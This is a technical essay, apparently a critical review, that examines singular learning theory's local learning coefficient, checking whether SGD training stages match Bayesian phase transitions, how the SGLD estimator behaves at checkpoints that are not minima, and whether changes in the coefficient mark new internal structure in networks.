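| 5⁺ | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Each of these LLCs is half the number of independent directions that change the loss. At the 6-gon, rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count and the LLC is 8.5. At the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary a little without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

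If these are losses per example, the first two terms of the free energy formula balance for the 5-gon and the 6-gon near n = 445. Chen and colleagues, whose approximation also includes a constant for each region, predicted a transition near 600. To test this, they sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo on ten datasets at each n, and sorted the samples by the polygon's number of corners and the number of positive biases. The samples shifted from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples, though the sorting became unreliable below about 400. This is good evidence that the formula can work with hundreds of examples, at least in a model with 18 parameters.

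They then trained the same network by SGD. One group of runs used 1,000 examples in batches of 20 for 4,500 passes, or 225,000 steps at a fixed n. These runs started at a 4-gon with a little noise, which made transitions from high loss easier to see. Another 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. Neither group used the usual random start. In both, the loss stayed near the values of known critical points for long periods and dropped suddenly in between. The estimated LLC was higher at critical points with lower loss, although the estimates were negative at the most degenerate ones. In this model, then, SGD spends long periods near the same polygons around which the posterior concentrates.

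The transitions match less well. SGD moved between variants of the 4-gon and sometimes went on to the 5-gon and then to 5⁺. It never went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which was the clearest transition in the posterior samples. At n = 1,000, the posterior is already past that transition.

The move from the 5-gon to 5⁺ also fits the theory poorly. The first two terms of the formula favor the 5-gon until there are about 1,600 examples, yet SGD moved away from it when trained on 1,000. But the difference in free energy at 1,000 is only about 3.4, so the smaller terms could reverse its sign.

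Chen and colleagues concluded that there is "no *necessary* relation" between transitions in the posterior and transitions in training. The posterior can switch between two regions even if they lie far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them. They proposed instead that each transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior at some n, an idea Murfet also described, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It allows for Bayesian transitions that SGD never makes.

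Their free energy calculations supported the hypothesis for all but two of the observed transitions, and were inconclusive for those two. This support is weaker than the sampling evidence for the 5-gon and 6-gon. Most of the transitions involve 4-gons, where the loss is not analytic and Watanabe's theorem does not directly apply. Some would also occur at small n, where the constants can decide the outcome. The hypothesis also does not predict when in training a transition will happen.

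### Opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues called the pattern in their training curves "opposing staircases" because the loss steps down while the estimated LLC steps up. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern in a network that learns to steer a mouse to cheese on a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but could be anywhere. The mouse's behavior changed in stages as training progressed. At first it moved up or left at random, then it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese.

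*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* reports average estimates of about 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases across 25 networks, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell at each transition. During the last phase, the estimate declined again although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. With some settings of the task, training skipped the middle phase.

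One would expect this pattern if SGD resembles the posterior, but other theories predict something similar. In deep linear networks that start with small weights, gradient descent moves from one saddle point to the next and adds a pattern each time, so the solution becomes more complex as the loss falls. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Levine describes a proof by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz of similar stages in two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few inputs. Because neither result requires a posterior, opposing staircases are better evidence that training has stages than that the stages are Bayesian.

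"Opposing staircases" is also the name of an open problem in Levine's survey for mathematicians. The problem is to prove or disprove the pattern in deep linear networks, where both the training path and the Bayesian answer are explicit. The first difficulty is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, while each plateau before the last is near a saddle. At a saddle, the volume of nearby parameters with loss below the saddle's value plus ε doesn't shrink to zero as ε does.

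Levine asks for a quantity that makes sense at saddles and suggests one candidate. The volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and the candidate is the exponent. The toy model y = a·b·x shows a problem with this choice. If the true slope is 1, training starts near the saddle a = b = 0, where the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about ab. The area in which |ab| is below ε is about 4ε·log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. Training ends on the curve ab = 1, where the exponent is 1/2, so the candidate falls during training when it should rise.

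The problem remains in networks of any size. Near any saddle, a surface separates parameters with loss above the saddle's value from those with loss below it. The parameters whose loss is within ε of that value form a band around this surface, and the band's volume is at least proportional to ε. The candidate exponent therefore cannot exceed 1 at any saddle, so it can't keep rising along a long staircase. Levine also suggests running the existing estimator along a simulated staircase to see whether its estimates rise even without a definition to justify them.

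### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

A direct link between SGD and the posterior would have to be derived from the equations of SGD. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei derived one by treating SGD near a minimum as a random process that approximately samples a posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) point out in *Almost Bayesian* that this derivation requires a quadratic minimum, and so excludes the degeneracy that singular learning theory is about. They try to extend the analysis to include that degeneracy.

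They start from the distance R(t) that the weights travel in time t. In ordinary Brownian motion, R(t) grows as the square root of t. Late in training, the weights of many networks move more slowly than that. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare SGD to a particle diffusing through porous rock, with the low-loss parameters as the pores. The LLC, λ, acts as the dimension of the pore space. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly the volume that SGD has reached grows with time. A relation from the physics of porous media then gives

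R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)).

The model also gives a steady state, a distribution over parameters that no longer changes as training continues. With one constant set to 1, it is

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D),

where L is the loss on the training data and D measures how freely SGD moves in the region. Apart from the prior, the Bayesian posterior has the same form with n in place of 1/D. On this account, SGD samples a tempered posterior, one at a different temperature, and the temperature depends on how accessible the region is.

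The derivation assumes large batches and a suitable learning rate, so that a single number can approximate noise that differs between directions. It also assumes that a steady state exists and that the LLC is constant throughout the region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that the LLC tends to be constant away from phase transitions, so their result describes SGD within a stage. Step 2 requires an account of how SGD moves from one stage to the next, which a steady-state result doesn't provide.

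They tested the growth of R(t) on image classifiers and small language models, and a power law fitted with r² of about 0.98 or higher. But the fit provides little evidence about the LLC, because they obtained d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ. Their theory also predicts that d_s is at most λ, but when d_s is calculated this way, λ cancels out and the prediction reduces to the fitted exponent being at most 1/2. The results from networks trained on handwritten digits are more independent. With large batches and low learning rates, the average estimated LLC correlated strongly with the total distance travelled.

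To test the steady state, they trained many identical small networks on a synthetic dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD put more probability on one cluster than the posterior did. After they adjusted for accessibility, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose the length scale that D depends on by comparing the theory's predictions with the observed SGD solutions, so fitting may account for some of the agreement. They also approximated the posterior with SGLD, which is itself a noisy form of gradient descent. The theory does not yet cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

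### Drift along the zero set

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, takes a more rigorous approach to a more limited question. Suppose training has already reached parameters with zero loss, and many such parameters connect to one another. Where does noise push the network from there? Larsson studies the equation

dX = −(1/η)·∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is any nonnegative analytic loss on a fixed dataset, B is Brownian motion and the learning rate η goes to zero. One unit of time in this equation corresponds to 1/η² training steps.

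As η shrinks, the process stays closer to the zero set. Larsson divides this set by LLC and multiplicity and finds a candidate for the limiting motion on each part. The motion drifts towards parts with a lower LLC, or with the same LLC and a higher multiplicity, and the drift grows without bound near them.

The earlier example V = w₁²w₂⁴ shows how this works. Its zero set is two crossing lines, with an LLC of 1/4 on w₂ = 0 and 1/2 on the rest of w₁ = 0. If the process starts on the line w₁ = 0, Larsson's heuristic calculation gives

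dw₂ ≈ −(2/w₂) dt + √2 dB.

The drift towards the crossing is 2 at a distance of 1 and 200 at a distance of 0.01. From a distance of 1, the process takes half a unit of time on average to reach the crossing, which is about 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 at 0.001. It then stays on the more degenerate line. The loss is zero throughout and the dataset never changes, so the learning rate alone determines how fast this happens.

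Larsson proves less than this picture suggests. The theorem shows that, after rescaling, the Dirichlet forms that characterise the random process converge to a form on each part of the zero set. Larsson leaves open whether the process itself converges and how to join the motions on different parts into one. The proof requires noise of equal strength in every direction and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

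That last assumption fits SGLD better than SGD. When a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the gradient on every batch is zero, so plain SGD stops moving. Larsson's process keeps moving because its noise doesn't come from the batches.

Larsson also points out that Watanabe's theory concerns the population loss as n grows, while the new result concerns the loss on a fixed sample as the learning rate shrinks. Nobody has rigorously connected the two. The new result offers a reason why an estimated LLC might fall when the loss is already low, as it did in the last phase of the mouse experiment. It doesn't explain opposing staircases, in which the estimate rises as the loss falls.

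### Two tests on grokking

Grokking is a useful test because the dataset is fixed and the training loss is already low when the network begins to generalise. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict how long the network takes to generalise by analogy with Arrhenius's law in chemistry, under which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its activation energy. If training behaves similarly, the logarithm of the time between memorising and generalising should change linearly with the difference in free energy between the two checkpoints.

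Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs for training. Only 168 grokked. In those runs, a line fitted to the data had a negative slope, but the difference in free energy accounted for little of the variation in grokking time. Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as agreeing with the hypothesis, although the hypothesis as written implies a positive slope when the inverse temperature is positive. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that had not grokked when training ended. Some of them might have grokked later, so omitting them could distort any relation with time.

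The same test on 60 runs of the toy model of superposition was inconclusive. The slope was positive when Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve before looking for transitions and negative with a cruder method.

The hypothesis might fail even with a better measurement. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, and the energy difference between the states doesn't determine that height. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work. The LLCs of the two endpoints cannot provide an estimate of the barrier, because each describes only the neighbourhood of its own minimum.

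*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* uses the LLC to predict which of two low-loss basins a Bayesian learner would favor, and leaves when SGD moves between them to experiment. To justify the Bayesian comparison, it cites Mandt and colleagues' approximation, which requires quadratic minima.

The paper derives LLCs for two-layer networks with squared activations that add modulo p. For a generalising solution that uses all K hidden units in a generic way, the LLC is K(3p − 1)/2. For a memorising solution with a frozen first layer, it is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. In the main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024, so the formulas give 80,896 for the generalising solution and between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising one.

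This is the reverse of the ranking that the paper's account of grokking requires. The two numbers are not really comparable, because freezing the first layer removes most of the directions in which the loss could rise. The generalising solution could also have a lower LLC if it effectively used fewer units, but it would have to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 to fall below even the upper memorising value. The formulas therefore do not establish that grokking lowers the LLC, and the evidence for that comes from the measured curves.

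Those curves are averages over 100 random starts. After the networks had memorised the training data, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs increased. The estimates used only training data, so their relation to generalisation is informative. But an estimate of the trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of curvature, behaved much the same way until the end of grokking, after which it rose while the estimated LLC continued to fall. The LLC therefore added little information beyond curvature during the transition.

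The fall in the estimate is consistent with a Bayesian preference for the more degenerate of two solutions with equal loss. But to leading order that preference holds at every sample size n, so it can't explain why a network first spends thousands of steps at the less degenerate one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* acknowledges that a complete theoretical link between the posterior and SGD is still missing.

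### Using the measurement without the posterior

An LLC estimate does not depend on any of these links, because the calculation doesn't use how the network reached a checkpoint. One could run the same estimate on a network trained with Adam or on one with weights set by hand, and it would still describe the loss around those weights.

Someone who uses the LLC only in this way doesn't need step 2, but the free energy formula then gives them no reason to expect a training run to pause at one level of loss and jump to another, or the LLC to rise when it jumps. The formula also no longer justifies Hoogland and colleagues' rule that plateaus in the LLC curve mark the boundaries between stages. A plateau then shows only that the estimate stopped changing for a while, and a researcher needs other evidence that one stage ended there and another began.

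Bifurcation theory might give another reason to expect stages, but it would have to predict which critical points a training run will visit. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis does not predict this, because applying it means taking a transition SGD has already made and looking for a Bayesian counterpart. A stronger test would use the losses and LLCs of known critical points to predict, before training, which transitions SGD will and won't make.

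## What an estimate means at a checkpoint that is not a minimum

Lau and colleagues define both the LLC and its estimator at a local minimum of the population loss. Most training checkpoints are not at such a minimum, because the loss is still falling. Step 3 of the proponents' argument is that an estimate at a checkpoint measures the degeneracy that matters for the stages of training. To support this step, they need to explain what the estimator measures away from a minimum.

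### A slope in one direction

Consider a model with one weight, and let u be the distance from the checkpoint. Suppose that the loss at u exceeds the loss at the checkpoint by

g·u + ½μu²,

where g is the slope and μ the curvature. If g is zero, the checkpoint is a minimum. Otherwise the minimum is at u = −g/μ.

The sampler draws u with probability proportional to exp(−nβ(gu + ½μu²) − ½γu²). This is a Gaussian with precision P (the inverse of its variance) and mean m, where

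P = nβμ + γ and m = −nβg/P.

The average of u² is m² + 1/P, so a perfect sampler would return

λ̂ = nβ(gm + ½μm² + ½μ/P).

Let nβ = 100, μ = 1 and γ = 100, so P = 200. At a minimum, where g = 0, the estimate is 0.25. This is half the theoretical value of 1/2 for a quadratic direction, because the Gaussian pull γ is as strong as the scaled curvature nβμ. If g = 0.1, the samples centre on u = −0.05, and the three terms are −0.5, 0.125 and 0.25, which sum to an estimate of −0.125.

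The estimate is negative exactly when the samples have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, which cannot happen if the checkpoint is a local minimum and the samples stay close to it. Apart from sampling noise, a negative estimate therefore means that the checkpoint is on a slope or that the chain has crossed into a lower basin nearby.

A positive estimate does not show that the checkpoint is a minimum. The slope subtracts

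(nβ)²·g²·(P + γ)/(2P²)

from what the curvature contributes. With these settings that is 37.5g², so the estimate stays positive until g reaches about 0.08. At g = 0.05 the estimate is 0.16. Someone who saw only this number could take it for a minimum more degenerate than the one that gave 0.25.

### How localization hides a slope

The estimate for a network sums the contributions of different directions, so the positive ones can outweigh the effect of a slope. Suppose a model has ten directions, each with curvature 100 and no slope, and one direction with curvature 0.1 and a slope of 0.2. The table gives the estimate at nβ = 100 as the localization γ increases.

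| Localization γ | Ten steep directions | Sloping direction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | −19.50 | −14.50 |
| 100 | 4.95 | −3.43 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 4.55 | −0.39 | 4.16 |
| 10,000 | 2.50 | −0.04 | 2.46 |

The slope is the same in every row, so the checkpoint is no nearer to a minimum at γ = 1,000 than it was when the estimate was −14.5. The estimate changes because a stronger pull suppresses the shallow direction well before it affects the steep ones. At γ = 1,000 it is close to 5, the value the steep directions would give by themselves, which is useful for measuring only those directions.

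In their guide to the estimator, Hoogland and colleagues attribute negative estimates to localization too weak to stop the sampling chain from escaping to better optima. They recommend setting the localization strength, γ, to the smallest value that prevents this. The advice makes sense if the checkpoint is near a minimum and the chain moves away from it. But if the checkpoint is on a slope, raising γ until the estimates turn positive only hides the sign that it is not at a minimum.

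If the loss curves upwards or is flat in every direction, a slope at the checkpoint lowers the estimate by at most (nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100 for their two-layer language model, which gives a limit of 4.7‖g‖². For a small transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its input, they used nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, which raises the limit to about 335‖g‖². A gradient of length 0.2 could therefore lower that transformer's estimate by up to 13, about as much as the estimate fell during the third stage of training. The slope could explain that fall only if it grew during the stage, which researchers could check by recording the gradient at each checkpoint.

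### Stable estimates

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that, far from a minimum, one might expect the chains to move in directions that lower the loss, so it is "a priori quite surprising" that the procedure works. They justify using it with two precedents and their own experience.

One precedent is the work of Lau and colleagues, where, according to Hoogland and colleagues, the estimator recovered the true learning coefficient both at minima constructed by hand and at parameters reached by SGD, which might not be exact minima. This supports estimates at the end of training, where a minimum is probably close, but gives little support for estimates at a checkpoint halfway through a stage. The other precedent is Chen, Lau and colleagues' toy model of superposition, where estimates during training seemed sensible except for negative ones at the most degenerate critical points.

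Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable throughout training once γ was strong enough. They searched for the regression network's sampler settings at the final checkpoint, then checked them at some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge near the start. They reused the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape. When they repeated the regression network's estimates with different random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training, while the estimate rose by 149 in its longest climb.

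The estimates are therefore reproducible, and their large changes are not sampling noise. But reproducible estimates can still be inaccurate. In the table above, a perfect sampler would return 4.16 every time at γ = 1,000, even though the checkpoint is on a slope. We also can't test accuracy directly at such a checkpoint, because it has no true LLC to compare with the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues call the theoretical explanation an open problem. They conjecture that the estimator might be measuring the LLC of some other potential, for which the current parameters are a critical point.

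### A coarser version of the data

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, propose that this other potential could be the loss on data stripped of the patterns the language model has not yet learned. A checkpoint halfway through training might be close to a minimum of that loss, and the estimator would then be measuring that loss's geometry.

A large matrix can hold the probability of each continuation given each context. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns called modes, ordered by strength. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations. In the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the word "to". Other modes predict closing brackets or line breaks. For two tokens that occur only as a pair, the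 mode's strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with a probability of one in a million has a mode of strength 0.001.

Dropping every mode weaker than some cutoff, and taking the nearest valid probability distribution, gives what Chen and Murfet call the effective distribution. They then compare two SGLD chains that start at the same checkpoint and receive the same random noise. One chain follows gradients computed from the real data, and the other follows gradients computed from the effective distribution. Their theorem limits how far the two LLC estimates can differ. With a constant step size, and leaving out error terms that can be made as small as one likes, the limit is

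nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B.

Here A bounds the difference between the gradients of the two losses, B bounds the difference between the losses, Q bounds the slope of the loss, and M bounds its curvature. All four bounds must hold throughout a region that contains every step of both chains.

Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for recent experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B. They consider Q below 10 reasonable because another group found gradients of about that size or smaller when training large language models. If Q is 10 and M is 20, the limit is 10A + 20B, so the estimates differ by less than 1 if the gradients differ by less than 0.05 and the losses by less than 0.025.

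### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that A and B are small. Chen and Murfet argue that both assumptions are plausible but do not derive them for a trained network. For A, they reason that a network has limited capacity to memorise rare pairs and has difficulty learning fine distinctions before coarse ones, so the modes it has not learned should contribute little gradient. Their argument for B treats every weak mode as a simple pair of tokens. Under pessimistic assumptions about the text, this argument requires contexts longer than 33 tokens, a length that modern language models easily exceed.

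The condition on curvature is harder to meet. The theorem requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 for the Pythia-6.9B settings. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of curvature for large transformers. The nearest figure they cite is a maximum of about 150 for a small image classifier. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which raises the limit to 120. They accept that the condition would be unrealistic if the true curvature were orders of magnitude higher. With Hoogland and colleagues' settings, the limit is only 4.6 for the language model and 0.2 for the regression network.

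Meeting this condition also changes what the estimate measures. If every curvature is below γ/(nβ), the Gaussian pull outweighs the loss in every direction. Each direction then contributes less than a quarter instead of a half, and the estimate behaves more like a sum of curvatures than a count of constrained directions. The theorem's protection against weak modes therefore applies only where the estimate is far from an LLC. Its conclusion could still hold elsewhere, since Chen and Murfet use the condition to keep the two chains close and do not show that it is necessary.

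The proof also requires large batches, although the advantage of SGLD is that it works with small ones. Chen and Murfet call this a weakness of their treatment. The chance that the bound fails grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. For the bound to hold 95% of the time over 100 steps, each batch gradient must have at most about a one in 100,000 chance of being off by more than the allowed amount.

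Even if these conditions hold, the defence works better at some checkpoints than at others. A pattern the network has finished learning contributes no slope, and one it cannot yet learn contributes very little. The patterns it is currently learning produce the gradient that is changing the network. Dropping one of these patterns changes the gradient too much for A to be small, but if we keep it, the checkpoint is not at a minimum of the effective loss. In the example with one weight, the slope left by the dropped patterns has to be below about 0.026 to change the estimate by less than a tenth.

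The defence therefore supports estimates taken on plateaus, between bursts of learning, more strongly than those taken where the LLC curve is steep. It fits Hoogland and colleagues' method well, because that method uses plateaus as the boundaries between stages. It applies less well to large models if, as Murfet expects, they are always in the middle of learning something. Chen and Murfet claim only that a trained parameter is more plausibly a minimum of the effective loss than of the true loss, and they say that they "do not completely resolve this point".

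If the estimate rises between two checkpoints and the network has learned more patterns by the later one, the two estimates describe different effective distributions, and so different loss landscapes. The free energy formula compares regions of a single landscape, so we can't use the difference between the estimates in that formula to explain why training moved from one checkpoint to the other. The difference could still be informative about what the network has learned.

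### Temperature as resolution

In Chen and Murfet's account, the sampler's temperature determines how coarse the effective distribution is. The factor nβ multiplies both terms of the limit, so at a larger nβ the same guarantee requires smaller A and B, which means keeping weaker modes that could be dropped at a smaller nβ. They expect rarer pairs of tokens to contribute to the estimate as nβ rises.

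The theorem limits how far this adjustment can go. If the curvature reaches 20 and γ is 300, nβ has to stay below 15. To get ten times the resolution, a researcher would have to strengthen the localization about tenfold, and the Gaussian pull would still dominate.

On this account, Vaintrob is partly right, because a practical estimate does not describe the true data distribution and its value depends on the scale at which one samples. Chen and Murfet, who cite Vaintrob on the importance of varying the temperature, say that researchers working on transformers have hardly studied how the estimates vary with β, beyond choosing a workable value.

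### Measuring from the checkpoint's own predictions

Another solution is to choose a loss that has its minimum at the checkpoint. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* does this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If θ is the checkpoint and u a change to its weights, the new loss is

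K(u) = E_x KL( p(y|x, θ) ‖ p(y|x, θ + u) ).

This quantity is never negative and is zero when the weights do not change, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of it, even one saved before training. The slope g drops out of the calculation, and the matrix of curvatures is the Fisher information matrix. The network can also represent its own predictions exactly, which guarantees relatively finite variance.

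K measures how far the weights can move before the network's predictions change, while the population loss measures how far they can move before the predictions get worse. The two agree if the network already predicts the true distribution perfectly. At other checkpoints they can differ a great deal, because K depends on the inputs in the data but not on the correct answers, so it rises when a badly wrong prediction changes, even if the change corrects it.

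The model y = a·b·x shows the difference. Let the true slope be 1, and let training start with both weights at 0.01. At a checkpoint where ab = c, with inputs and noise of unit variance, the KL loss for new weights a′ and b′ is ½(a′b′ − c)². Its minima form the smooth curve a′b′ = c, so the LLC is 1/2 at every checkpoint, even though the model learns the slope during training.

For the same model with equal weights, the curvature across the curve is 2c. At nβ = 100 and γ = 100, the estimate rises from almost zero at the start to about 1/3 at the end. This rise comes entirely from curvature, since the exponent λ is constant. Replacing the loss thus removes the slope, but the estimate still depends on the sampler's settings and can change when the LLC does not.

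Whether the new question is better depends on the purpose. K suits step 4 because a mechanism produces the network's actual predictions, right or wrong, and researchers can measure an ablation's effect with the same divergence. K is less suited to step 2 because its posterior is that of a learner trained on labels from the checkpoint itself. The geometry of that posterior therefore gives no reason to expect training on the real data to move to another region.

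### How far the samples move

These interpretations all assume that the samples stay near the checkpoint. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* tested this in Pythia-1B. The test covered five components and the full model at each of four checkpoints, for a total of 24 cases with two chains each. The loss was the model's error in predicting closing brackets.

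With standard settings (γ = 100, nβ = 636 and 160 steps), the sampler moved the weights by a median of 2.96 times their typical size at a step size of 0.00001, and 6.88 times at 0.0001. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region that the paper defines as preserving the model's predictions. That region excludes any change larger than half the weights' typical size, so displacements this large are outside it by definition. The predictions had also changed. At the smaller step size, the median KL divergence from the checkpoint was 1.56 nats, almost eighty times the paper's limit of 0.02.

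Most of the estimates were also negative (21 to 24 of the 24 cases). At the smaller step size their median was −172, and it fell to −544 when nβ was 1,700. Most of the movement was random noise, but the small pull of the loss gradient was enough to fine-tune the model on the bracket strings. For the full model at the last checkpoint, the average loss along the chain was 0.81, compared with 1.38 at the checkpoint. The chain moved downhill as in the one-weight example, but in a billion dimensions, because Pythia's training had never minimised the loss on these particular strings.

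The paper's earlier sweep used a much weaker localization and nβ = 1.77. It moved the weights by 4.76 times their typical size, and the full model's loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to that of a uniform guess.

Stronger localization keeps the weights close to the checkpoint, but then the loss stops influencing the samples. Limiting the weights' movement to about 5% of their typical size takes a γ of around 700,000. With nβ = 636, a direction would need a curvature of about 1,100 before the loss mattered as much as the Gaussian pull. The paper concludes that such a chain samples only the prior, which is Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. The average loss over this noise still measures the total curvature, but measuring that doesn't require a posterior or a sampler.

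These results come from one model and one kind of text, and the negative estimates depend on the choice of loss, since a loss averaged over Pythia's training data would have had less slope. The displacement is probably more general, because it comes from noise that does not depend on the loss. At Chen and Murfet's settings for Pythia-6.9B, noise and localization alone would spread each weight by about 0.03 to 0.06. The corresponding spread in the Pythia-1B chains was about 0.04 at the smaller step size, and their predictions no longer resembled the original model's. The assumptions of the effective-distribution theorem would have to hold across a region that wide.

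The paper's remedy is to fix the region in advance and use only samples inside it, instead of relying on γ to keep them there. Those who prefer the standard sampler can at least report how far the weights moved and how much the predictions changed with each estimate.

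## Whether a change in degeneracy must mean a change in structure

Suppose researchers could read off the exact LLC at every checkpoint, with no sampler and no doubt about whether the checkpoint is a minimum. Step 4 of the proponents' argument, that a change in degeneracy marks a change in implementation, would still need a defence. Levine describes the jumps in the estimated LLC as moments when a new piece of internal structure forms, though he calls the validation preliminary. A description like this could mean any of three things:

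- Every change in the LLC reflects new structure.
- Every new structure changes the LLC.
- A change in the LLC makes it more probable that new structure has formed.

A single counterexample refutes a claim about every change or every structure. The claim about probability is harder to refute, but it supports weaker conclusions about any particular bend in a curve.

### A path along which only the LLC changes

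The model f(x) = ab²x has two weights. It multiplies the input by b twice, then by a. If the true function is zero and the inputs and noise have unit variance, the excess loss is a²b⁴/2, half the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the earlier examples. As in those examples, the LLC is 1/4 on the line b = 0 and 1/2 on the rest of the line a = 0.

The LLC is 1/2 at the point (a, b) = (0, 1) and 1/4 at (1, 0). A path of zero excess loss joins the two points. Along it, b falls from 1 to 0 while a stays at 0, and then a rises from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0.

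| (a, b) | After the first b | After the second b | Output | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | x | x | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0.5) | x/2 | x/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Every point on the path is a minimum, so the LLC is well defined throughout. The model computes the zero function at every point, yet the LLC halves at the origin. Training could plausibly follow the first part of this path, because the drift that Larsson calculated pushes a noisy process along the line a = 0 towards the crossing.

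A proponent can answer that we should look at how the model implements the function, rather than at the function itself, and that the implementation depends on which weight is zero. At (0, 1), the model carries the input to the last step and multiplies it by zero there, while at (1, 0) it loses the input at the first step.

This difference affects learning. Moving the zero weight by 0.1 gives the model a slope of 0.1 at (0, 1) but only 0.01 at (1, 0). If the data changed so that the true slope became 1, gradient descent would start learning immediately from (0, 1) but would not move from (1, 0) without noise, because the gradient there is zero in both weights. With 10,000 examples, the log n term also makes a Bayesian learner favor the neighbourhood of (1, 0) by about 10 to 1, ignoring smaller terms.

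The answer is good, but it depends on a broad idea of structure. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* separates the question of whether a network represents a variable from the question of whether it uses that variable. Researchers test the first with a probe, a linear map fitted to predict the variable from the network's internal activity, and the second by intervening on the network. A probe would find x inside the model at (0, 1) but not at (1, 0). But setting either weight to zero leaves the output unchanged at every point on the path, so by the standard of intervention, the model has no mechanism at either end and none forms along the way.

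Counting which weights are switched off as part of the structure also creates a problem for the claim that every new structure changes the LLC. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is then a change of structure, because the last weight is switched on, but the LLC is 1/4 and the multiplicity is 1 at both points. In this model the LLC depends only on whether b is zero.

### What counts as structure

Both sides of the dispute over ab²x agree on the loss, the function and the LLC at every point, so they disagree mostly about what "structure" means.

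One way to settle the question is to define structure by geometry. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, describe programs as singularities or, equivalently, as phases of the Bayesian posterior. A physical computer's memory is never in an exactly discrete state, so they take the statement that the code on its tape "is" w to mean that the machine is in a phase, a local minimum of the free energy that includes the state we associate with w. On this view a program is a region with a certain shape, much as ice is a phase that includes many arrangements of molecules.

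If we define a network's structure as the local geometry of its loss, every change in the LLC reflects a change in structure, because two points with different LLCs cannot have the same local geometry. But this makes the claim true by definition, so no experiment could count against it, and a researcher who saw the LLC change would learn nothing more from being told that the structure had changed. We would still have to ask whether structure in this geometric sense matches the components and variables that interventions find.

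Proponents are fairly open about this. Wang and Murfet write that their method shapes internal structure "according to a very specific notion of structure", one tied to singular learning theory. Murfet and Troiani are more cautious. They pick features of programs that computer scientists already recognise and ask whether each one has a detectable effect on the geometry. Because the answer could be no, this tests the link between structure and geometry better than a definition would.

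Their hypothesis also concerns the whole geometry around a point, which contains much more information than the LLC. One of their examples is a program that handles different inputs along separate control paths. Misreading a program entry on one path never causes an error on the other path's inputs, so the mixed second derivatives between entries on different paths are zero, and the Hessian splits into blocks. The LLC does not capture this block structure. If the loss is quadratic in four directions and constant in the rest, the LLC is 2 whether the four directions form one block or two.

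Some flat directions come from changes that offset one another, and these show how parts of the program work together. Others come from changes that are irrelevant to the output, and these may only show that the test inputs never reach a part of the program. In Murfet and Troiani's machine that looks for an A, 24 of the 26 directions that are flat to second order are of the second kind. An LLC adds up the contributions of both kinds, so a change in the LLC doesn't show which kind changed.

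Lau and colleagues, replying to Skalse, give a case in which a parameter plainly isn't part of an algorithm. Their model has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and blends two functions chosen in advance:

f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 when the true function is f₁ and 1/16 when it is f₂. As in the earlier model with b³, the low value comes from the exponent on a weight, so the LLC mostly reflects how the model blends the two functions.

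Lau and colleagues find the example contrived because the weights of a real network seem to them closer to "source code" than to "tuning constants". If they are right, differences in the LLC between networks should usually be related to the algorithm, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof. The model ab²x falls somewhere between that example and a real network, because the exponent on b comes from using one weight twice, which some real architectures do.

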